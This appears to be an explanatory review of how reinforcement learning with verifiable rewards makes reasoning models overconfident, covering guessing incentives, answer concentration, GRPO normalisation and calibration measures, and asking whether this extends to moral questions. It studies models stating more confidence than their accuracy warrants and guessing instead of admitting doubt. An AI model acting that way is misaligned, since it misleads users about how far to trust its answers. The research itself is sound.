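# Effects of verifiable-reward reasoning training on confidence in moral questions

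## Verifiable rewards, confidence, and questions without an answer key

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having a program check each answer and reward only correct ones. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. It is the usual way to produce a reasoning model, a language model that has learned to write out long reasoning before it answers, either through RLVR itself or from the outputs of a model trained with it. Reasoning models do well on hard problems, but they are often more confident than their accuracy warrants, because rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing and gives no credit for admitting doubt.

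People ask the same models moral questions about abortion, eating meat, or whether to report a friend. No program can check those answers. Researchers can investigate whether the decisiveness that training instils on mathematics also appears in moral judgments, but they first have to define "confidence" and decide what could count as too much of it.

### One training step

In one step of RLVR, a model might receive the prompt "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" The answer is 24. The model writes several independent responses, say eight, each with its own reasoning and final answer, and they differ because sampling is random. Suppose two end in 24, five end in some other number, and in the last one the model writes that it cannot work the answer out.

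A checker then marks all eight. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of fully open models, describes a typical checker for mathematics, which tidies the format of the final answer, compares it with a reference answer using algebra software, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The quality of the reasoning doesn't affect the score. The two correct responses get 1, while the five wrong numbers and the admission of defeat all get 0.

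The update compares each response with its siblings. If $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ in a group of $G$, its advantage is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

Here the group average is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others −0.25. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that every token (a word or piece of a word) in the correct responses becomes somewhat more probable in its context, and every token in the others somewhat less. A clipping rule keeps single updates small. The process then repeats with the next batch of problems. If all eight responses had been right, or all wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing, so the Olmo developers drop such groups. Before training their smaller model this way, they also removed any problem it already solved more than 62.5% of the time.

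*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt. The original version also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. In the example, that would turn +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58. Ettinger and colleagues leave out the division because it inflates the weight of problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

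The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the later stages of training. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models had relied on a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which responses people prefer. Tulu 3 replaced the reward model with a function that checks answers. It gave 10 points for a correct answer and none otherwise, and subtracted a penalty that grew as the model drifted from its starting point. Olmo 3 has no such penalty, so the model is freer to move away from its starting point.

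### Where the step sits in training

RLVR normally comes late in training, and Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, followed the usual order. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitated about 2.3 million example responses, many with long reasoning. In preference training, it saw pairs of responses to the same prompt and learned to favour the better one. The response treated as better came from a large model and the other from a small one, so human preference played little part. RLVR came last, on roughly 105,000 prompts.

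Even that last stage is not purely verifiable, because about a fifth of its prompts are general chat, where another language model scores the responses between 0 and 1.

Not every developer follows this order. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what later training does to six base models, includes Apertus 1.5, whose developers ran reinforcement learning before preference training, and a variant of Olmo 3 that goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. A finished reasoning model and an ordinary chat model are each the product of several training stages, so a difference in confidence between them could come from any stage. Comparing the same model immediately before and immediately after RLVR is a cleaner test. Switching on a model's thinking mode makes it reason at length without changing its weights, so it tests the effect of reasoning rather than training.

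### Four readings of confidence

A model's confidence is how strongly it commits to an answer. Researchers read it in four ways.

One measure of confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the answer's tokens. For an answer of $m$ tokens with probabilities $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_m$, a common summary is the geometric mean, $\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \ln \ell_i\right)$, which does not shrink merely because an answer is long. Another measure is agreement among repeated samples, which is the share of $n$ samples that give the most common answer. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines both in this form. Answer entropy, $-\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$, where $p_a$ is the share of samples giving answer $a$, measures how spread out the samples are across all answers and equals 0 when the model always gives the same one.

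Verbalized confidence is a probability or rating that the model states in its reply. Wording also conveys confidence, as in the difference between "certainly" and "I think". To convert such wording into numbers, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) borrows from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions ranging from "impossible" to "definite". The conversion is unreliable when a language model does it. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites evidence that the numbers then depend heavily on the scoring model's own tendencies.

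The four measures of confidence can differ for a single answer. Suppose a reasoning model concludes that 360 has 24 divisors. When it writes its final answer, the probability of "24" is 0.99, because its reasoning has already reached that answer. In ten fresh runs it answers 24 six times, 18 three times and 20 once, which gives an agreement of 0.6 and an entropy of about 1.3 bits. Asked for a number, it states 95%, but it writes "the answer is probably 24", which most readers would take to be well short of certainty. These numbers are invented, but Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that models do typically commit to an answer while reasoning, and that this inflates the probability of the final answer.

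The token probability of an answer can also give conflicting measures of a model's confidence, depending on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer and the model's stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset when measured the first way, and overconfident in all 20 when measured the second way.

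A model's stated confidence can also be unreliable. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini gave a usable confidence rating on only 3 of 50 competition mathematics problems, and its ratings stayed around 92% on a test where its most common answer was nearly always wrong. On 50 graduate-level science questions, agreement among samples tracked correctness best, but the relationship was too weak and the questions too few to establish which measure is better. A finding that training "raised confidence" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure of confidence changed.

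### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, of the answers it gives at 70% confidence, 70% are correct. The standard summary of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to the bins' sizes:

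$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here are ten answers that fall into three bins:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The ECE is 0.19, and nearly all of it comes from the top row. MIT's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* (2026) uses the same case, a model that is 95% sure and right half the time, to explain that miscalibration is worse than plain error because the user has no cue to seek a second opinion.

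A model can have a perfect ECE without separating its correct answers from its wrong ones. Six of the ten answers are correct, so a model that gave 60% for every one of them would have an ECE of 0, but a user couldn't tell which answers to trust. The Brier score does take this separation into account. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), averaged over answers. The ten answers in the table score 0.31, a flat 60% scores 0.24, and a score of 0 requires full confidence in every correct answer and none in any wrong one. A model also gets its best expected score by stating the actual probability that its answer is right. If that probability is 70%, stating $q$ gives an expected score of $0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2$, which is lowest at $q = 0.7$.

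A third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, regardless of the size of the scores; 0.5 is chance. Damani and colleagues measured the same RLVR-trained model's confidence in two ways on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Verbalized confidence and answer probability had almost the same ECE, 0.37 and 0.36, but their AUROCs were 0.50 and 0.72. The model's token probabilities therefore gave some indication of which answers were wrong, even though its stated confidence gave none.

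### When nobody has the answer

Computing any of these measures requires knowing whether each answer was correct. A contested moral question is one that informed people disagree about and no accepted procedure can settle. Nobody can mark answers to such questions correct or incorrect, so ECE and the Brier score cannot be computed, and it isn't obvious what they would mean if they could.

Part of the uncertainty in a moral case is about facts, though. For example, a woman with dementia may ask every evening where her husband is, years after his death. Her family, deciding whether to tell her, may not know how much the news would distress her or whether she would remember it an hour later. A model's predictions about these facts could be checked and scored like any others. But even if the family knew that she would grieve each time and forget by morning, some people would still hold that she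 is owed the truth, and others that repeating it is cruel. This remaining uncertainty is about moral principles, and a model could be far too confident about them even if it were perfectly calibrated on the facts.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the AI company Anthropic describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. It asks Claude to treat moral questions with the same rigour and humility as empirical ones, and to try to have "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". It also considers deliberately vague answers dishonest when they are given to avoid controversy, so hedging on everything would not meet the standard either.

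It is unclear what such calibration should be measured against. The constitution leaves open whether there is a true ethics binding on every rational agent. If there is, calibrated moral confidence has a clear meaning, but nobody has the data to test it. Otherwise, the term would first have to be defined more clearly. Researchers therefore use substitutes for the correct answer, two of which are common.

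The spread of human judgments is the more developed of the two. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that the usual shortcut of treating the majority's answer as correct gives misleading calibration scores. Suppose 60 people in 100 would spare the widow the truth. A model that puts 60% on that answer matches the public exactly. But its top answer is always the majority's, so on such cases it has 100% accuracy and only 60% confidence, which gives an ECE of 0.40. A model that puts 95% on the same answer has an ECE of only 0.05. On a real dataset with 100 human labels per item (about whether one sentence follows from another, not about morals), a perfect predictor of the human votes had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier.

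Their remedy is to compare the two distributions directly. For a model's probabilities $f_c$ and the human shares $\pi_c$ over the possible answers $c$, the error on one question is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |f_c - \pi_c|.$$

The 60% model now scores 0 and the 95% model 0.35. The choice of measure matters in practice. A standard recalibration technique cut the classifier's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but reduced its average distance from the human votes only from 0.26 to 0.22. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) takes a related approach to hate-speech detection, using human disagreement to decide when a model should abstain from giving a definite answer.

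The weakness is that people can agree and be wrong. Large majorities have accepted slavery, and a model that matched their near-unanimity would have scored well. Being good at disagreement modelling, or predicting what share of people would give each answer, is also compatible with any degree of moral confidence. A person can know that half the country disagrees with her and remain certain. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, measured disagreement and certainty separately in 54,827 verdicts on 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum. Where the forum split nearly evenly, the smaller side was sometimes more certain. In their experiment, 15.9% of judgments weakened after participants saw how others had divided, without any arguments, compared with 5.3% in a control group. A benchmark built on human votes can therefore reflect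 what the voters had just seen.

The other substitute is to judge in advance which questions are open. Researchers sort questions into settled ones, where a model should commit itself, and open ones, where it should acknowledge the dispute or abstain. This doesn't depend on counting opinions, so a question can be marked as open even when the people consulted happen to agree. But someone must decide which questions are open, and the model's score will depend on who decides. Informed people dispute, for example, whether the moral status of animals is an open question. Labeling a question as open also implies that 99% confidence is too high without establishing whether 70% would be.

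### Three claims

It is easy to run together three claims about RLVR that need different evidence.

1. RLVR harms calibration on questions with checkable answers. ECE and the Brier score, taken before and after training, can test this directly.
2. The harm extends beyond those questions. This is a claim about spillover, a change in behaviour on questions unlike the ones in training, such as questions that lack the information needed to answer them. Here the test is whether the model still abstains when it should.
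3. The harm reaches contested moral questions. With no correct answers to count, "harm" has to mean that training moves a model's commitment further from the spread of human judgments, or makes it hand down verdicts on questions that someone had marked as open.

None of these follows from the one before it. A model could become overconfident about algebra without changing how it answers moral questions. A model that is dogmatic about ethics may have become so during preference training, before RLVR began.

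## How rewarding only correct answers produces overconfidence

Four mechanisms could make a reasoning model overconfident. First, the reward scores a wrong guess no lower than no answer. Second, the updates concentrate the model's samples on the answer it already gives most often. Third, a division in GRPO can favour extreme predictions over accurate ones. Fourth, a model that reasons first has usually reached its answer before it writes the final token, so that token's probability is close to 1 whether or not the answer is right. Some of these mechanisms could change how a model answers in general, while others depend on the questions and rewards in its training.

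### Guessing costs nothing

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly. Under the usual reward, answering earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing has a higher average reward whenever $p$ is above zero.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves a more general version, in which abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is about which answer the grader will accept. Each possible grader marks every response right or wrong, gives abstentions 0 and accepts at least one response. The probabilities of acceptance therefore add up to at least 1 across all responses. If the number of responses is finite, at least one must have a positive probability of being accepted, and that response has a higher expected score than abstaining.

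In the example of the divisors of 360, the response that abstained had the same advantage as the five wrong numbers, −0.25. Some researchers score errors at −1 instead of 0, as Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) did for one of their models in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. This doesn't help, because an abstention then scores −1 too and the update only compares responses with each other. To encourage abstention, the reward has to score it higher than an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses such a rule for short factual questions. A correct answer scores $1-\tau$, a wrong one $-\tau$, and an abstention 0. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, answering scores $p-\tau$ on average, which is better than abstaining only if $p$ exceeds $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.85$, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one −0.85. Setting $\tau$ to 0 gives the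 usual RLVR reward, under which answering scores better on average than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being correct.

The usual reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues write it as a function of the model's answer and the reference answer, so a model that writes "24, and I am 95% sure" gets the same reward as one that writes "24, and I am 50% sure". *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that calibration doesn't emerge from a correctness reward and that developers have to train for it separately.

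A model may not learn the policy that maximises its reward. Training can discourage abstention only if the model sometimes abstains, and then only when another response in the same group is correct. If all eight responses fail, every advantage is zero and the abstention is not penalised. On a problem that a model solves 1% of the time, eight attempts all fail about 92% of the time. RLVR therefore penalises abstention mostly on problems the model has a fair chance of solving, and hardly ever on those it almost never solves. A model that learned only from these penalties would answer the first kind of problem and could still abstain on the second.

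Leading models seem to have learned to answer even when wrong answers are penalized. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 of them on questions from school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The prompts stated a penalty for wrong answers (1, 5, 25 or 100 points), allowed abstention, and asked for the highest expected score. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, a 100-point penalty makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. The models almost never abstained at any penalty, and as the penalty rose, their expected score soon fell below the score for always abstaining.

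It is hard to say how much of this comes from RLVR, which is an especially pure case of an incentive that exists elsewhere too. Preference training can also teach models that abstention is unhelpful, and the 11 models were not compared with their versions from before RLVR. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace confident falsehoods to pretraining and argue that benchmarks which count only accuracy then reward unwarranted guessing. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blames later training more broadly for scoring "I don't know" no better than an error.

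### Concentration on the leading answer

The same reward also affects how a model spreads its answers. Imagine a set of questions that look alike to the model. The correct answer is A for 60% of them and B for 40%, and the model has found no way to tell which is which. If it answers A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.$$

| Share of samples answering A | Expected reward | Agreement among samples | Accuracy of the most common answer |
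|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.52 | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 0.56 | 80% | 60% |
| 100% | 0.60 | 100% | 60% |

A model that answers in proportion to the odds gets an average reward of 0.52, and its agreement exactly matches the accuracy of its most common answer. Every increase in $q$ raises the reward, so training moves the model towards always answering A. It then gets an average reward of 0.60, and its agreement is 100% while its accuracy is 60%, for an ECE of 0.40. Training has not made the most common answer more accurate, because the majority answer over many samples from the original model would already have been right 60% of the time.

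Real mathematics problems have fixed answers, so a 60/40 split between two answers reflects the model's ignorance, not chance. If training taught the model to tell which problems have which answer, full confidence in each answer would be justified. The model becomes overconfident when training makes its answers more consistent without teaching it that distinction.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, make the stronger claim that, unless the objective rewards entropy, any optimal solution puts all its probability on a single correct response. But their proof shows only that one optimal solution does this. Any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, so a model that can solve a problem in five ways would earn no more by using only one. Certainty is also not a fault on a problem where every response is correct. They argue more convincingly that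 it becomes a fault because a model with extreme probabilities on a training problem will have similarly extreme ones on problems that resemble it, even where the correct answer is different.

Answer entropy does fall in practice. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses per question on mathematics benchmarks from several models before and after RLVR. Accuracy rose and answer entropy fell in every comparison. For ProRL, a small model with unusually long RLVR training, average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. Its answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, even though its developers had added several features to keep it exploring different solutions. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.3% and answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61.

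Kim and colleagues sorted questions by difficulty and sampled 256 responses to each from two small Qwen models (open models from the Chinese company Alibaba) and from RLVR-trained versions of them. Sorting by difficulty matters because a fall in entropy on questions that a model has learned to solve is not a sign of overconfidence. Entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the original model had never or almost never solved. On those questions, the trained models often settled on a wrong answer. After training, the smaller model failed all 256 attempts on 16.7% of the test questions that it had previously solved one to four times.

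Their explanation is that easy questions control the updates. A group of responses to a very hard question usually contains no correct answer, so it doesn't change the model's weights. Easier questions in the same batch do, and this also affects how the model answers the hard ones. The model thus becomes more consistent on questions where it received no useful feedback.

Their accuracy figures also fit the 60/40 example. RLVR raised the larger model's single-attempt accuracy by 8.7 points, from 54.9% to 63.6%, but raised the accuracy of its most common answer by only 3.0 points, from 76.5% to 79.5%. Much of the single-attempt gain seems to have come from the model more often giving answers that were already its most common before RLVR.

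### Why entropy falls

Two studies examine the causes, but both focus on token entropy, the model's uncertainty about each next token. Token entropy can rise while answer entropy falls. In Wu and colleagues' comparisons, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 for ProRL and from 0.18 to 0.29 for the DAPO model, even as their final answers became more concentrated. A model can vary its wording and reasoning while reaching the same answer more often.

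Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, derived an approximation for how one update changes token entropy. The direction depends on whether the token belonged to a correct response and on how likely it was beforehand:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct response | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong response | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

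A token counts as likely if its probability exceeds $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's predictions at that point, in natural logarithms. With a 60/40 split the threshold is 0.51, so A is likely and B is unlikely. Out of 100 answers from that model, 36 are correct As and 24 are wrong Bs, which both push the model towards A. The other 40, 24 wrong As and 16 correct Bs, push it back towards an even split. The updates towards A outnumber the others 60 to 40, and the gap widens as A becomes more common. The derivation assumes that the model's predictions in different contexts are independent, which isn't true of real networks, but its estimates had rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72 with the entropy changes the researchers measured. It also holds for PPO and RLOO, two other common algorithms, so the effect isn't specific to GRPO.

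Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested such causes by changing one part of the training at a time. They trained a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters on about 17,000 problems. Its token entropy was about 0.366 before training and 0.118 afterwards, and it fell to 0.018 when they made four updates from each batch of responses instead of one. Four things mattered:

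- **Rewarded tokens.** When the researchers trained only on tokens whose advantage was zero or positive, entropy fell to 0.015. When they trained only on those whose advantage was zero or negative, it rose to 0.884.
- **Clipping.** The clipping rule limits how much an update can multiply a token's probability. Its upper limit mostly affects unlikely tokens, so it holds back answers that are rare but correct. Raising that limit from 20% to 28% left entropy at 0.539, above where it began.
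- **Repeated updates.** Taking more updates from the same responses exaggerated whichever trend was already under way.
- **Narrow data.** A model trained on 616 similar problems ended at 0.024, though it was about as accurate as one trained on the full set.

Preventing the loss of token entropy need not reduce accuracy. Jin and colleagues added a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level, and the model averaged 45.4% on the mathematics benchmarks, against 45.0% without the bonus. Lower entropy was associated with worse calibration. After ordinary GRPO, the model assigned higher probabilities to both correct and incorrect responses, and the difference between the two narrowed. Penalising entropy strengthened both effects and rewarding it weakened them, which suggests that the entropy loss contributes to the miscalibration.

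### Dividing by the spread of the rewards

With the division that the original version of GRPO includes, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

With an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, the division scales all the advantages in a group by the same factor, so it changes how much each problem counts relative to the others but not which responses training favours within a problem. In the 60/40 example, it doesn't change the relative weight of problems either, because the spread of rewards is the same whether the correct answer is A or B.

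That changes when the model predicts the probability of an uncertain event. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) rewarded a model with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. For a prediction of $\hat p$, the reward was $\ln \hat p$ if the event occurred and $\ln(1-\hat p)$ if it didn't. Like the Brier score, this reward is highest on average when the model states the true probability.

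Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and a group contains three predictions, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. When the event occurs, the rewards are −0.36, −0.22 and −0.11, which are close together. When it doesn't, they are −1.20, −1.61 and −2.30, which are much further apart. Averaging over the two outcomes gives these advantages:

| Prediction | Average advantage without division | Average advantage with division |
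|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +0.06 | −0.54 |
| 0.8 | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | +0.44 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes training favour the most extreme prediction instead of the true probability. If an event has a 70% chance of occurring, a prediction of 0.9 should lose enough in the other 30% of cases to outweigh its more frequent small gains. But the division enlarges the gains far more than the losses, because the rewards are closer together when the event occurs. For example, a gain of 0.12 over the group's average becomes 1.20, while a loss of 0.60 becomes only 1.32. The gains and losses are then almost the same size, so the more frequent outcome determines the direction of training. This distortion reinforces itself, because it pushes predictions further from 0.5, which increases the difference in the spread of rewards between the two outcomes.

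Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. The model trained with GRPO predicted 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below. Removing the division reduced its ECE from 0.239 to 0.002. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in cells. On gene suppressions not seen in training, its ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without. Accuracy hardly changed in either experiment. PPO and RLOO, which don't divide in this way, also produced well-calibrated predictions.

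These experiments are strong evidence about the division but only weak evidence about ordinary RLVR, which rewards correct answers and doesn't score probabilities. The problem is more relevant to methods that try to repair calibration by adding a confidence score to the reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that these methods typically use GRPO with the division. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for a reward based on the Brier score but did not train a model to confirm it.

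Models can also lose entropy without the division. One of the two RLVR-trained models that Kim and colleagues examined was trained with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that omits the division, and its answers still became more concentrated.

### The answer token copies the reasoning

The probability a model assigns to its final answer may be a poor measure of its confidence. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, studied three Qwen3 models on common-sense questions and on judging whether a user's prompt was safe or unsafe. The models reasoned first, then gave their decision as a single token. Before any further training, they sampled 64 responses per question and found that the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to 99.9% of them, depending on the model and task. The probability was nearly as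 high when the decision was wrong.

They then replaced the reasoning behind a model's choice with a passage the same model had written for another question, which ended in a different option, and had the model decide again. The decision flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the model was again almost certain. The decision token therefore follows the conclusion of the preceding text, and its probability doesn't reflect whether that text was about another question or whether the conclusion might be wrong.

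This limits what RLVR can do for calibration. Reinforcement learning can only make some of a model's existing responses more common. If nearly all of them end in a token with a probability near 1, there are almost no well-calibrated ones to favour. GRPO training made the Qwen3 models more accurate but left the distribution of their token probabilities almost unchanged. ECE fell mostly because accuracy rose towards the models' confidence, which stayed near 100%. The same models gave a much wider range of probabilities and were better calibrated when fine-tuned to answer without reasoning.

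In this experiment, RLVR preserved the models' existing overconfidence. The Qwen3 models could already reason at length before the experiment, so the results don't show whether an earlier stage of training created that overconfidence. A near-certain token after long reasoning is poor evidence that a model would reach the same answer again. Repeated sampling tests this directly because each run includes fresh reasoning.

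### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that the problem runs deeper, because the update that best improves accuracy works against calibration. Let $R$ be the reward of a response, $\phi$ the confidence it expresses, $c$ the model's average confidence and $\ell$ a measure of calibration error. They compare the direction that raises accuracy with the direction that lowers calibration error, and find that their inner product is

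$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\operatorname{Cov}(R, \phi).$$

A negative value means that the two directions oppose each other. In an overconfident model, more confidence means more error, so $\partial \ell/\partial c$ is positive. The covariance is also positive if correct responses tend to express more confidence than wrong ones. When both are positive, the value is always negative.

Suppose that two of eight responses are correct and state 90% confidence, while the six wrong ones state 70%. Average confidence is 75% and accuracy is 25%. RLVR makes the two correct responses more common, and because they state higher confidence, average confidence rises even though the reward doesn't depend on it. Training would also reinforce an assertive tone, or any other trait, if it were more common in correct responses.

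However, the derivation is incomplete because it treats accuracy as fixed when calculating how to improve calibration, even though the update is meant to raise accuracy. If training succeeded completely in the example, the model would state 90% confidence and always be right, so it would go from 50 points overconfident to 10 points underconfident. In general, if each response has a fixed stated confidence between 0 and 1, confidence minus accuracy changes in proportion to $\operatorname{Cov}(R,\phi) - \operatorname{Var}(R)$, which is never positive. The accuracy update therefore doesn't increase overconfidence on the training problem.

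Rewarding only correct answers can widen the gap between confidence and accuracy on problems outside the training set, where the model has learned to be confident but not to answer correctly. An experiment by Ma and colleagues is consistent with this. After they trained Qwen3-8B on one collection of mathematics problems, its average confidence on another, the 2024 AIME competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence increased.

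Other results suggest that the conflict between accuracy and calibration depends on the training method and that developers can avoid it. Ma and colleagues found that two existing methods that combine accuracy and calibration in one objective lost some accuracy compared with GRPO. They avoided most of that loss by training the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives conditions under which a single reward encourages both accuracy and calibration. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, both improved together on mathematics and on code.

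### What could carry over to moral questions

The incentive to guess is the easiest of these mechanisms to connect to moral questions, because it rewards ending every response with a definite answer, and a model can do that on any subject. A confident tone, reinforced because it accompanies correct answers, could carry over in the same way. A model with both habits might answer a question about euthanasia as if it were solving an equation. But RLVR rewards these habits only on problems with correct answers, and a model could learn to limit them to such problems. *Honesty over Accuracy* found that models almost never abstained, which makes a general habit of answering more plausible, although all its questions had correct answers.

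Concentration might partly carry over to moral questions, even though what a model learns about a type of algebra problem has no obvious bearing on whether to report a friend. Kim and colleagues showed that, at least within mathematics, answers can become more uniform even on questions that contribute almost nothing to the training updates. Jin and colleagues found a weaker effect outside mathematics. They measured the model's uncertainty about the text of prompts, which fell after mathematics training for general instructions as well, though less than for competition problems. If the effect extended to moral dilemmas, a model that had chosen one side in 60% of samples might choose it in 80%, with no new reason to prefer it.

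GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards is the least likely cause to matter. It produces extreme predictions when the reward scores probabilities, which ordinary RLVR on mathematics doesn't do. It could do harm if a developer used GRPO to train a model to predict moral disagreement, for instance by rewarding it for predicting how randomly chosen people would judge a dilemma. The model could then predict 99% when the true split is 60 to 40.

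Models probably already copy their decisions into the answer token on moral questions, with or without further RLVR. Two of the four datasets that Yaldiz and colleagues used asked whether prompts were safe, which is closer to a moral verdict than algebra is, and the answer-token probabilities were just as high there. Experiments on moral confidence are therefore easy to misread, because a model in thinking mode could give "permissible" a probability of 0.99 in one run and give "impermissible" the same probability in a fresh run.

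## Calibration measured on questions with checkable answers

ECE depends on accuracy as well as confidence, which complicates comparisons of a model before and after RLVR. If a model is overconfident in every bin, the formula reduces to

$$\text{ECE} = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy},$$

so a model can become more confident and still end up with a lower ECE, provided its accuracy rises by more. If the model is underconfident in some bins, its average confidence is below the sum of its accuracy and its ECE. The sum is therefore an upper limit on average confidence.

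### Before and after RLVR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, with ordinary RLVR as a baseline for their own method. One version learned from 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question comes with two paragraphs that contain the answer, and the researchers removed one or both from two-thirds of the questions. Another version learned from 15,000 mathematics problems. The researchers then measured both versions' verbalized confidence on the trained task and on unfamiliar datasets, including trivia, common sense and graduate-level science.

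Two papers from autumn 2026 contain similar baselines. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics and also tested them on six datasets of factual and multi-step questions. One was a model from Meta's open Llama family that had already been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports results for Qwen3-8B trained on either mathematics or code, with each version tested on both. All the figures below use verbalized confidence.

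| Study and model | Trained on | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 41.2% → 56.9% | 0.54 → 0.40 | 43.5% → 47.6% | 0.49 → 0.50 |
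| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 55.6% → 66.6% | 0.42 → 0.32 | 51.4% → 47.2% | 0.34 → 0.48 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B | Mathematics | 33.2% → 59.5% | 0.63 → 0.35 | 46.0% → 40.5% | 0.44 → 0.53 |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 43.9% → 70.6% | 0.47 → 0.20 | 45.5% → 49.5% | 0.42 → 0.32 |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Qwen3-8B | Code | 45.5% → 58.1% | 0.42 → 0.18 | 43.9% → 56.4% | 0.47 → 0.34 |

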